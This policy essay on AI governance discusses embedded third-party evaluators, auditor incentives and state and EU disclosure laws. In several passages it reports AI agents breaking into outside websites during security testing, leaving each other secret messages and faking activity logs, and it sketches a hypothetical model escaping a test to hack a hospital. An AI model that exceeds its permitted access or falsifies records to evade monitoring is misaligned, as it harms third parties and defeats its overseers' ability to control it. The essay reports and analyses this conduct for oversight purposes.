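In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic calls this access "employee-like".

METR's best-known findings came from a narrower arrangement that began earlier. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how fast Anthropic's research was moving. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

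OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. On 12 September he pledged to match Anthropic and give evaluators employee-level access. The November agreements provide "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz is glad that the work is happening but doesn't think this fulfils the pledge.

Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Its team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI testing four claims:

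- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI provides selected models and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), along with relevant training data, monitoring records and access to researchers.

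METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Limiting a pilot to a single training run is reasonable, and the largest run is the obvious choice. But OpenAI's worst known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, grew out of training and security evaluations that its own staff had judged safe to continue. An evaluator who can examine only what the developer thinks is important will tend to miss what the developer misses. Nuclear inspectors can enter any part of a plant, and embedded evaluators need similar access, perhaps the right to inspect a few runs of their choice each year.

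### Who controls publication

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions but can redact non-public information. METR can disclose that Anthropic has used this right and whether any finding depends heavily on the redacted material.

Apollo's contract with OpenAI is similar. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encouraged and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

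The contract has a stricter rule for conversations with staff, which Apollo can't publish information from unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in October. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

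The rule has a reasonable purpose, since engineers get things wrong and a report shouldn't present gossip as fact. But it also gives management advance notice of what somebody has told the evaluators, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who. Staff would have reason to keep quiet, particularly since OpenAI has dismissed researchers who dealt with outside evaluators. It would be safer to let Apollo publish a claim that two employees had made separately, with OpenAI's denial beside it.

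### Five minimum conditions

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on what makes embedded evaluation credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions, and none of the autumn's arrangements meets all of them.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
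| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence: developers don't own the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on the findings | METR mostly meets it. Accenture doesn't, because it is a major customer | Doubtful for Goodfire, given the reported bid |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree | Partly met, with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks | Mostly met, with four assessors on different tasks |
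| Transparency: limited redactions and a direct line to the board | Partly met. METR can flag redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from its November report | Partly met. Apollo can flag redactions but needs attestation for what staff tell it |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR has its own money but could lose its access. Accenture could lose its fee | Weak, because OpenAI need not renew a pilot |
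| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Closest with METR's six-person team | Not met |

Several signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, including METR and Transluce, and would benefit from wider access and safer funding. That is a reason to read the letter's conditions with some care, though they are sensible and would be familiar to any financial auditor. The larger problem is that the letter still lets developers choose their evaluators, without giving the evaluators power to stop anything.

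### What METR found at Anthropic

Under the arrangement at Anthropic, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were probably improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. After October 2025 the scores rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous on "about twice".

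METR also estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain that estimate was. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The paper's model treats progress as depending on research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and part of the acceleration should be attributed to that extra computing power.

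Outsiders can't settle this disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a decent reason, since a safety audit shouldn't help others do AI research faster. But METR noted that readers now have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Its earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did not have this problem. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no undisclosed redaction there was important to its conclusions. Redaction will probably get worse as evaluators move on to questions closer to developers' commercial secrets.

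METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was slightly below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

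The difference matters because a factor of two is the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, so the public report understated the acceleration. This is probably the best argument so far for embedded evaluators, because nobody outside the company could have made the comparison without seeing the private report.

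### Who acts on the findings

METR can publish a finding but can't make Anthropic respond to it. Here Anthropic did respond, or at least moved in the same direction. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's report came out on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already met the threshold (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. Since the company was already close to saying so, METR may have hastened the statement by only a few weeks.

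Even a government supervisor with legal powers may fail to use them. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, found that supervisors had spotted serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. An evaluator with no legal powers should expect a weaker response, so its contract needs to specify who must respond to its findings. For example, a developer could promise that its board will reply to every serious finding within thirty days, publish the reply, and not release the model concerned until it has done both. The board committees required by the White House accord would be a natural first choice for this role.

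### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 a court order has required many of the state's more polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The regulator certified the auditors and could revoke their certification.

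Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the others, the experimenters changed several things together:

- **Selection:** they assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- **Pay:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
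- **Re-checks:** independent technical staff went back to a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

The researchers also took their own measurements at plants in both groups. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Their readings bunched just under the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors simply wrote down a number that would pass.

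Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

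The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got all of the changes. A designer who copies only the random assignment, or only the pool, may not get the same result.

### What the Gujarat result implies for AI audits

Developers now choose their own evaluators, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors, and some developers also pay them. An evaluator that hopes for another contract, or another four months of access, has the same reason to be lenient as those auditors had. The Gujarat experiment suggests that changing this arrangement would work better than relying on the good character of developers or evaluators.

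A shared fund could choose and pay outside evaluators fairly cheaply. If the accord's six signatories each paid $30 million a year into a pool that none of them controlled, they would raise $180 million a year and answer Anthropic's complaint that no such pool exists. For each major model, the fund's managers could draw a lead evaluator by lot from those qualified to assess a given risk. They could then pay a second evaluator to repeat a tenth of the tests without seeing the first one's results.

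In the Gujarat study, the plants' auditors favoured numbers just under the limit. Similarly, Anthropic's private estimate of its own acceleration in August was just under the threshold of two, and the public report put the figure below two without showing how close it was. One such estimate proves very little, and it may well have been honest. But a regulator that received fifty of these reports would want to see the numbers behind them and count how many were just below the threshold.

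The analogy is also weaker because nobody can yet measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system as reliably as a technician can measure the particulates in a chimney. Two technicians using standard equipment should get about the same answer. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If two honest evaluators can disagree this much, it is hard to tell from a re-check whether the first evaluator made an honest mistake or did the developer a favour. Re-checks would work best on narrower questions, such as whether a model can complete a specified cyberattack or whether the developer ran the tests it said it ran.

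Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a good supply of interchangeable auditors. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and perhaps two or three organisations that can competently assess a given risk. Drawing lots among three candidates who all know each other doesn't provide much independence. The Gujarat plants cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them, in the worst cases by closing them. More honest reports about AI models might change very little if nobody has the power to act on them.

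### Licensed private evaluators

One way to add a public authority is for the government to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to audit or certify AI developers. The government decides what level of safety it wants, each IVO works out how to test for it, and each developer hires an IVO. As with other plans for private governance, supporters hope competition will improve the tests. They also expect private bodies to pay enough to attract experts.

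California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was an early attempt. Its original version would have had the attorney general license the private bodies and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. The bill failed. Connecticut has since chosen to pilot IVOs, and Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the idea in Congress through the FRONTIER Act.

Critics object that developers would still choose and pay their own evaluators, so an IVO that failed too many models would lose customers to a more lenient one. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could shop around for the best rating. SB 813's legal defence would have made the problem worse, because a lenient IVO's certificate would also have helped developers in court.

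Defenders reply that the government can revoke a bad IVO's licence, and that an IVO whose certified model causes a disaster would never find another customer. Both replies have some force, but Gujarat's auditors could also lose their licences, and most of them misreported anyway. Regulators rarely revoke licences because the step is so drastic, and a reputation for leniency may attract customers until a disaster happens. A fairly simple remedy would be a law that keeps the licensed private bodies but lets the regulator assign them, pay them from a levy on developers and re-check some of their work. IVOs would still compete on methods, since the regulator could assign more work to those whose results hold up best. A pilot would be a good place to try this, because a state could apply the new arrangement to a random half of the developers and compare them with the rest.

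### Mandatory insurance

Another solution is to require developers by law to insure themselves against the harm their models cause. The insurer would choose the evaluator, and it would want an honest assessment before setting the premium because it would lose money if the evaluator was too lenient. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, supports compulsory insurance as part of a wider reform of liability.

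Nuclear power has worked this way for decades. Each US plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that, all the operators share the cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. AI developers currently have no such incentive to care about each other's safety.

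Insurance does least to prevent the worst outcomes. If a policy covers $5 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $5 billion accident as in a $500 billion one, so it has no reason to pay for tests that would prevent only the larger one. Weil would address this by letting courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Insurers also price risks from past claims, and there are none for a model that escapes its developer's control. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Compulsory insurance could therefore work well for ordinary harms like fraud or faulty advice, but governments would still have to deal with catastrophes themselves.

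### Government evaluators and prior approval

Two proposals in Congress, neither of them law as of early December 2026, would involve the government more directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes both alongside the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how the regulator would learn that a model is dangerous.

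The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, much as resident inspectors work at nuclear plants, and it comes closer to that model than any other proposal. The evaluators would see a model during training and could notice problems that never reach a release decision, as at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company couldn't choose or remove them. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for eighteen months, which is a long time if developers are moving twice as fast as before.

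Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. The developer would have to produce enough evidence of safety or wait, whereas an embedded evaluator has to find a problem and persuade somebody to act. But because the requirement applies only at release, it would not cover models that a developer uses only internally. Those may well be the most dangerous, and METR found that developers were already using them to help build their successors.

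Under either bill, the government would need people who understand frontier models and will work for a government salary. The regulator could hire METR or Apollo for some of the work, and they would then answer to the regulator instead of the developer. Government evaluators could come under political pressure, as the inspectors general did in January 2025. It would help to give them fixed terms and a duty to report to Congress, and to let private evaluators continue their own evaluations and publish separately.

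The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would do more to address the dangers that have appeared so far, nearly all of which arose before release. They would be stronger still if the MONITOR Act's approval requirement backed them, since a developer that will soon need the regulator's consent is unlikely to hide its training records. Until Congress passes a law, a developer can achieve part of this by paying into a pool and letting someone else pick the evaluator at random.

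## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

An embedded evaluator can read a developer's records because the developer has agreed to it. Everyone else depends on what the developer tells them, and developers have reasons to say little about their failures. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have therefore required frontier developers to make disclosures. Companies that sell shares to the public also have older disclosure duties under securities law.

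### Requests and schedules

One of the two main ways governments reveal information is by answering requests under freedom-of-information law. A US federal agency normally has twenty working days to answer. If it withholds a record under one of the law's exemptions, the requester can appeal within the agency before going to court. The agency usually has to give the court a list of what it is withholding and why, and the judge can read the records privately before ruling.

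Other information comes out on a schedule, whether or not anyone asks. Senior officials file reports on their finances every year, inspectors general report twice a year, and listed companies publish accounts every quarter.

A schedule covers only what its drafters anticipated. A request can cover records nobody anticipated, but the requester has to suspect that they exist. In June 2026, no outsider would have thought to ask OpenAI for records of its agents getting around network restrictions. Requests are also expensive to handle, and US federal agencies receive more than a million a year.

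Nearly all the disclosures developers must make are scheduled rather than made on request. California requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but nothing obliges them to answer. Stockholders with a proper purpose can inspect some of a Delaware company's records, and regulators can demand documents in an investigation, but journalists and academics have no such right.

Outsiders can't get the most sensitive information from the government either, because California and New York both exempt developers' incident reports from their public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services runs an online portal for these reports, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page invites members of the public to use it too.

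### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California was the first state to pass such a law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It addresses catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

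New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they bring the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on transparency and incident reporting (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)).

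In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duties and the code of practice offers a way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
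| Public | Safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Authority only | Incident reports, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The same | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
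| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and whatever other laws require | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $1.2 billion in Europe and $1 million in California for a single violation. California's penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

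The table leaves out a few differences between the two states. California's framework must describe how a developer "approaches" ten topics, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. New York's must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, which leaves less room for generalities. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amendments, also makes large developers pay the costs of the office that supervises them and file a statement of their ownership every two years. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a listed company only has to name owners of 50% or more, which most listed companies don't have.

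Neither state sets a minimum standard of safety. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer must follow its own framework, but it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore drop a commitment up to 30 days before explaining why. This is still an improvement, since before SB 53 a developer could change its policy without announcing or explaining the change.

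On disclosure, the government borrowed from the companies. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers already published safety frameworks as an industry practice, but some reported too little. The legislature made the practice compulsory. The duty to report incidents merely resembles older rules for banks and nuclear plants.

### An incident on day 0

Suppose that on Monday, 1 March 2027, a listed developer discovers that one of its models has escaped from an internal test and broken into a hospital's computers. The model is a version of one the developer sells in Europe. Some equipment failed as a result, and a patient was injured.

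| Day | Who must hear by then | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A suitable public authority, such as the police | California and New York allow 24 hours if anyone is still in imminent danger |
| 3 | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| 4 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the public | Four working days, if the developer decides on day 0 that the incident matters to investors |
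| 5 | The EU's AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 15 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| 33 | The AI Office again | An update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| 306 | State lawmakers | Annual reports with anonymised totals, due on 1 January 2028 |

The hospital isn't in the table because neither state's AI law requires the developer to warn the victim. Other laws might, but a designer shouldn't rely on that. The hospital can do the most with the information and needs it on day 0.

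The public hears on day 4 only because the developer is listed. If it were private, people might learn nothing until the annual reports, which will combine the incident with others and leave out the developer's name. Even a listed company can delay the announcement, because the four days run from its own decision that the incident is material. SEC rules forbid unreasonable delay, but a board that took two weeks to decide would not have to announce the incident until day 18.

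Now suppose the model broke in but nobody was hurt. Under both state laws, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Unless the break-in fits another part of the definition, the duties to report to California and New York no longer apply. The EU's five-day deadline still applies if the breach was serious.

### OpenAI's disclosures in the summer of 2026

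California's definition failed its first real test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

That conclusion is debatable. One part of California's definition requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. In late August, after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Under SB 53, the developer is the first to judge whether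 this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI announced the attack in July, but only after Hugging Face had. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to a security evaluation. If that activity had been reportable and all three sets of rules had applied, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 30 June, the AI Office by 2 July and California by 12 July.

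In fairness to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face came later, so the company took a few weeks at most to disclose it. But the dates are a good argument for short deadlines. New York's deadline would have expired a week before OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, so a regulator could have asked about the evaluations before they resumed, whereas California's would have expired after that date.

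Other disclosures took much longer. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a German website, and the public learned of it from Reuters on 4 September, at least 96 days later. Koch and co-authors, who help whistleblowers at AI companies, write that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. More cases, involving an Australian health website and US government sites, emerged later in September.

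OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." The company also published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, let in outside investigators, and asked for a stronger law. But the investigators agreed to cover only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and not to examine how well OpenAI had responded, so their report can't show how long OpenAI knew about each incident before it told anyone.

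The break-ins Anthropic found after OpenAI's announcement were already months old, which is a different problem. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, conclude that no independent body would have found the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes licensed private evaluators, and this conclusion supports the case for using them, but it is hard to dispute.

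A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have made Anthropic look any sooner. It may even discourage developers from looking, because they only have to report what they find. New York's rule is slightly better, since its deadline can start running once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The designer of such a rule should also require developers to search their logs at fixed intervals and to report what they searched as well as what they found.

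### What investors learn

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the SEC. The statement must include whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. After that, the company files annual and quarterly reports and announces certain major events within days. The SEC reviews the registration statement but doesn't vouch for the company. The cover of Anthropic's statement says that the commission has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

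Anyone can read these filings, so they give investors no information that the public can't also see. In its 2026 filings, Anthropic disclosed information it had not made public before, including the founders' voting power and the terms of Broadcom's loans. The most important disclosure was its statement on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its public risk report in August, it had placed itself below that threshold.

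The threat of lawsuits probably makes companies more careful in these documents. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them, and their losses could run to billions of dollars. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, and the penalty is at most $1 million.

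Regulators have also punished companies for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that its filings had presented the misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk when the company knew it had occurred. Lawyers who remember that case would not want Anthropic to keep saying for long that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic may also have changed the wording because its estimate changed, or because METR's report of 5 November made the old wording hard to defend.

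Securities law is a poor substitute for a safety rule because it protects investors' money. Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion, so a break-in that cost it $200 million would amount to less than 0.02% of its value, and its lawyers might reasonably decide that investors don't need to know. The same break-in could ruin the company that was broken into. The rules also don't cover a developer that stays private and raises money from a few large funds.

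### Models used only inside the company

Most duties to publish begin when a developer releases a model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that keeps its best model to itself never has to publish a report on it. Yet the summer's incidents arose in internal training and testing, and developers use internal models to help build the next ones.

California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. In New York, the state office must agree to any alternative schedule. The EU's code calls for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop other models.

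Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, complain that neither California's law nor the code specifies what information a developer should give. They propose a list:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on benchmarks of AI research, and their share of the company's internal computing |
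| Usage | What tasks they do, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors them, whether it has tried to defeat its own monitors, and results from tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Which uses it bans, roughly how many employees have access, and what it will do if a model behaves worryingly |

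The list covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code, even if customers can use it too. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could escape the duty by releasing a model to a few customers.

The share of model-written code changes that a human reviews may be the most valuable figure for a developer to disclose. Suppose models write 10,000 changes to a developer's training code each month. If experts reviewed 90% of them in January and 30% in June, the number of unreviewed changes would rise from 1,000 to 7,000. Benchmark scores don't measure this, and competitors would learn very little from a single percentage.

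Other items are riskier to publish. If a developer reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may feel pressure to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would give such figures to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements, and publish only summaries. They suggest updating benchmark scores every 90 days or after each major new internal model, whichever comes sooner. They admit that their preferred benchmarks may soon be too easy to be informative, so a regulator should name the tests in guidance it can revise quickly rather than in a statute.

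A less convincing argument is that even embarrassing disclosures benefit developers, because outsiders can find dangerous practices before they cause an accident. This is true over several years, but an executive who has to finish a model this month may see it differently. That is a good reason to make the disclosures compulsory.

### Security, trade secrets and boilerplate

The strongest argument for secrecy is that a report on a break-in can teach other people how to repeat it. California's legislature gave this as its reason for exempting incident reports from public-records law. This argument justifies withholding the technical details, but not the fact that an incident happened, its date or the developer's name.

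Developers can deal with much of this by giving different information to different audiences. The victim would get what it needs to repair its systems, the regulator the full report, and the public a short notice within days. Evaluators could get enough access to test the safeguards themselves. Charnock and colleagues mention that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, which Anthropic could fix without publishing how to exploit them.

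Trade secrets are harder, because developers have real ones but can also use them as an excuse to withhold information. Both states require a developer to describe each redaction, justify it as far as it safely can, and keep the original text for five years. A federal agency gives a court a similar list in a freedom-of-information case, but no court receives the developer's list, and nobody routinely compares the original with the published version.

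A state could appoint an independent reviewer to read the unredacted documents and order a developer to restore anything it had no good reason to remove. With only a handful of large developers, the reviewer might read a few dozen documents a year. The reviewer would need technical training and strict rules on future employment, since any developer would pay well to learn its rivals' secrets.

The most common problem with scheduled disclosure is probably boilerplate. California requires a basic report for each new model, listing the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. An ordinary product page contains nearly all of that. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, but an accurate summary can still contain almost no useful information.

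Disclosure can work when people receive specific figures. From the late 1990s, US water suppliers had to report contaminants to their customers each year, and the larger ones had to mail the report to every household. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated in 2008 that the mailing requirement had cut the larger suppliers' violations by 30–44%. But those reports compared each contaminant with a legal limit, and AI has no comparable agreed limits. Until it does, a regulator could at least make every developer answer the same numerical questions, so that readers can compare companies and track changes from year to year.

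### Compliance in the first year

Very little is known about whether developers obey SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". California's attorney general is investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but Mission Local's account mentions no penalty. The first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027, and it will leave out the best-known AI incident of the year if the state keeps to its reading of the law.

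Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, tips from whistleblowers (whom the law also protects) and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

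The law's supporters describe its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. The report accepts that California must ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Its authors know the system well, but their closeness to it may be a concern. One has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now an executive at Anthropic.

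OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened as well. It had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked the state to amend it "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state released its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

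The most urgent amendment would simply require developers to report any case in which their model enters someone else's computer system without permission, whether or not anybody is hurt. New York may be able to do this sooner than California, because its Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law.

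## Protecting employees who report problems

A duty to report incidents works only if someone inside the company notices a problem and passes it on. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter from twenty House Democrats that gives this account, citing The New York Times.

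Employees who get an answer like that can drop the matter or risk their jobs by taking it to someone else. Whistleblower law tries to reduce that risk.

### What a whistleblower law has to settle

The law has to specify what employees may report, whom they may report it to, what counts as retaliation, who must prove what, and what employees receive if they win a retaliation case. A gap in one of these rules can make the others useless. For example, an employee who reports a real danger to someone the law doesn't designate to receive reports may have no protection.

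US law protects federal employees who report breaches of law, mismanagement, or substantial and specific dangers to the public. They need only reasonably believe what they report, so they keep their protection if they make an honest mistake. They can tell almost anyone, including a journalist, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. Even then, they can go to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation.

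In 2003, soon after warning air marshals of a hijacking plot, the US government planned to take them off overnight flights. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, told a reporter about the plan, and the government fired him for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because an agency's own regulation can't remove a disclosure from the protection of whistleblower law; only a statute or a secrecy order from the president can. Otherwise an agency could ban any report it disliked. A private company's confidentiality policy can come close to letting the company ban reports it dislikes.

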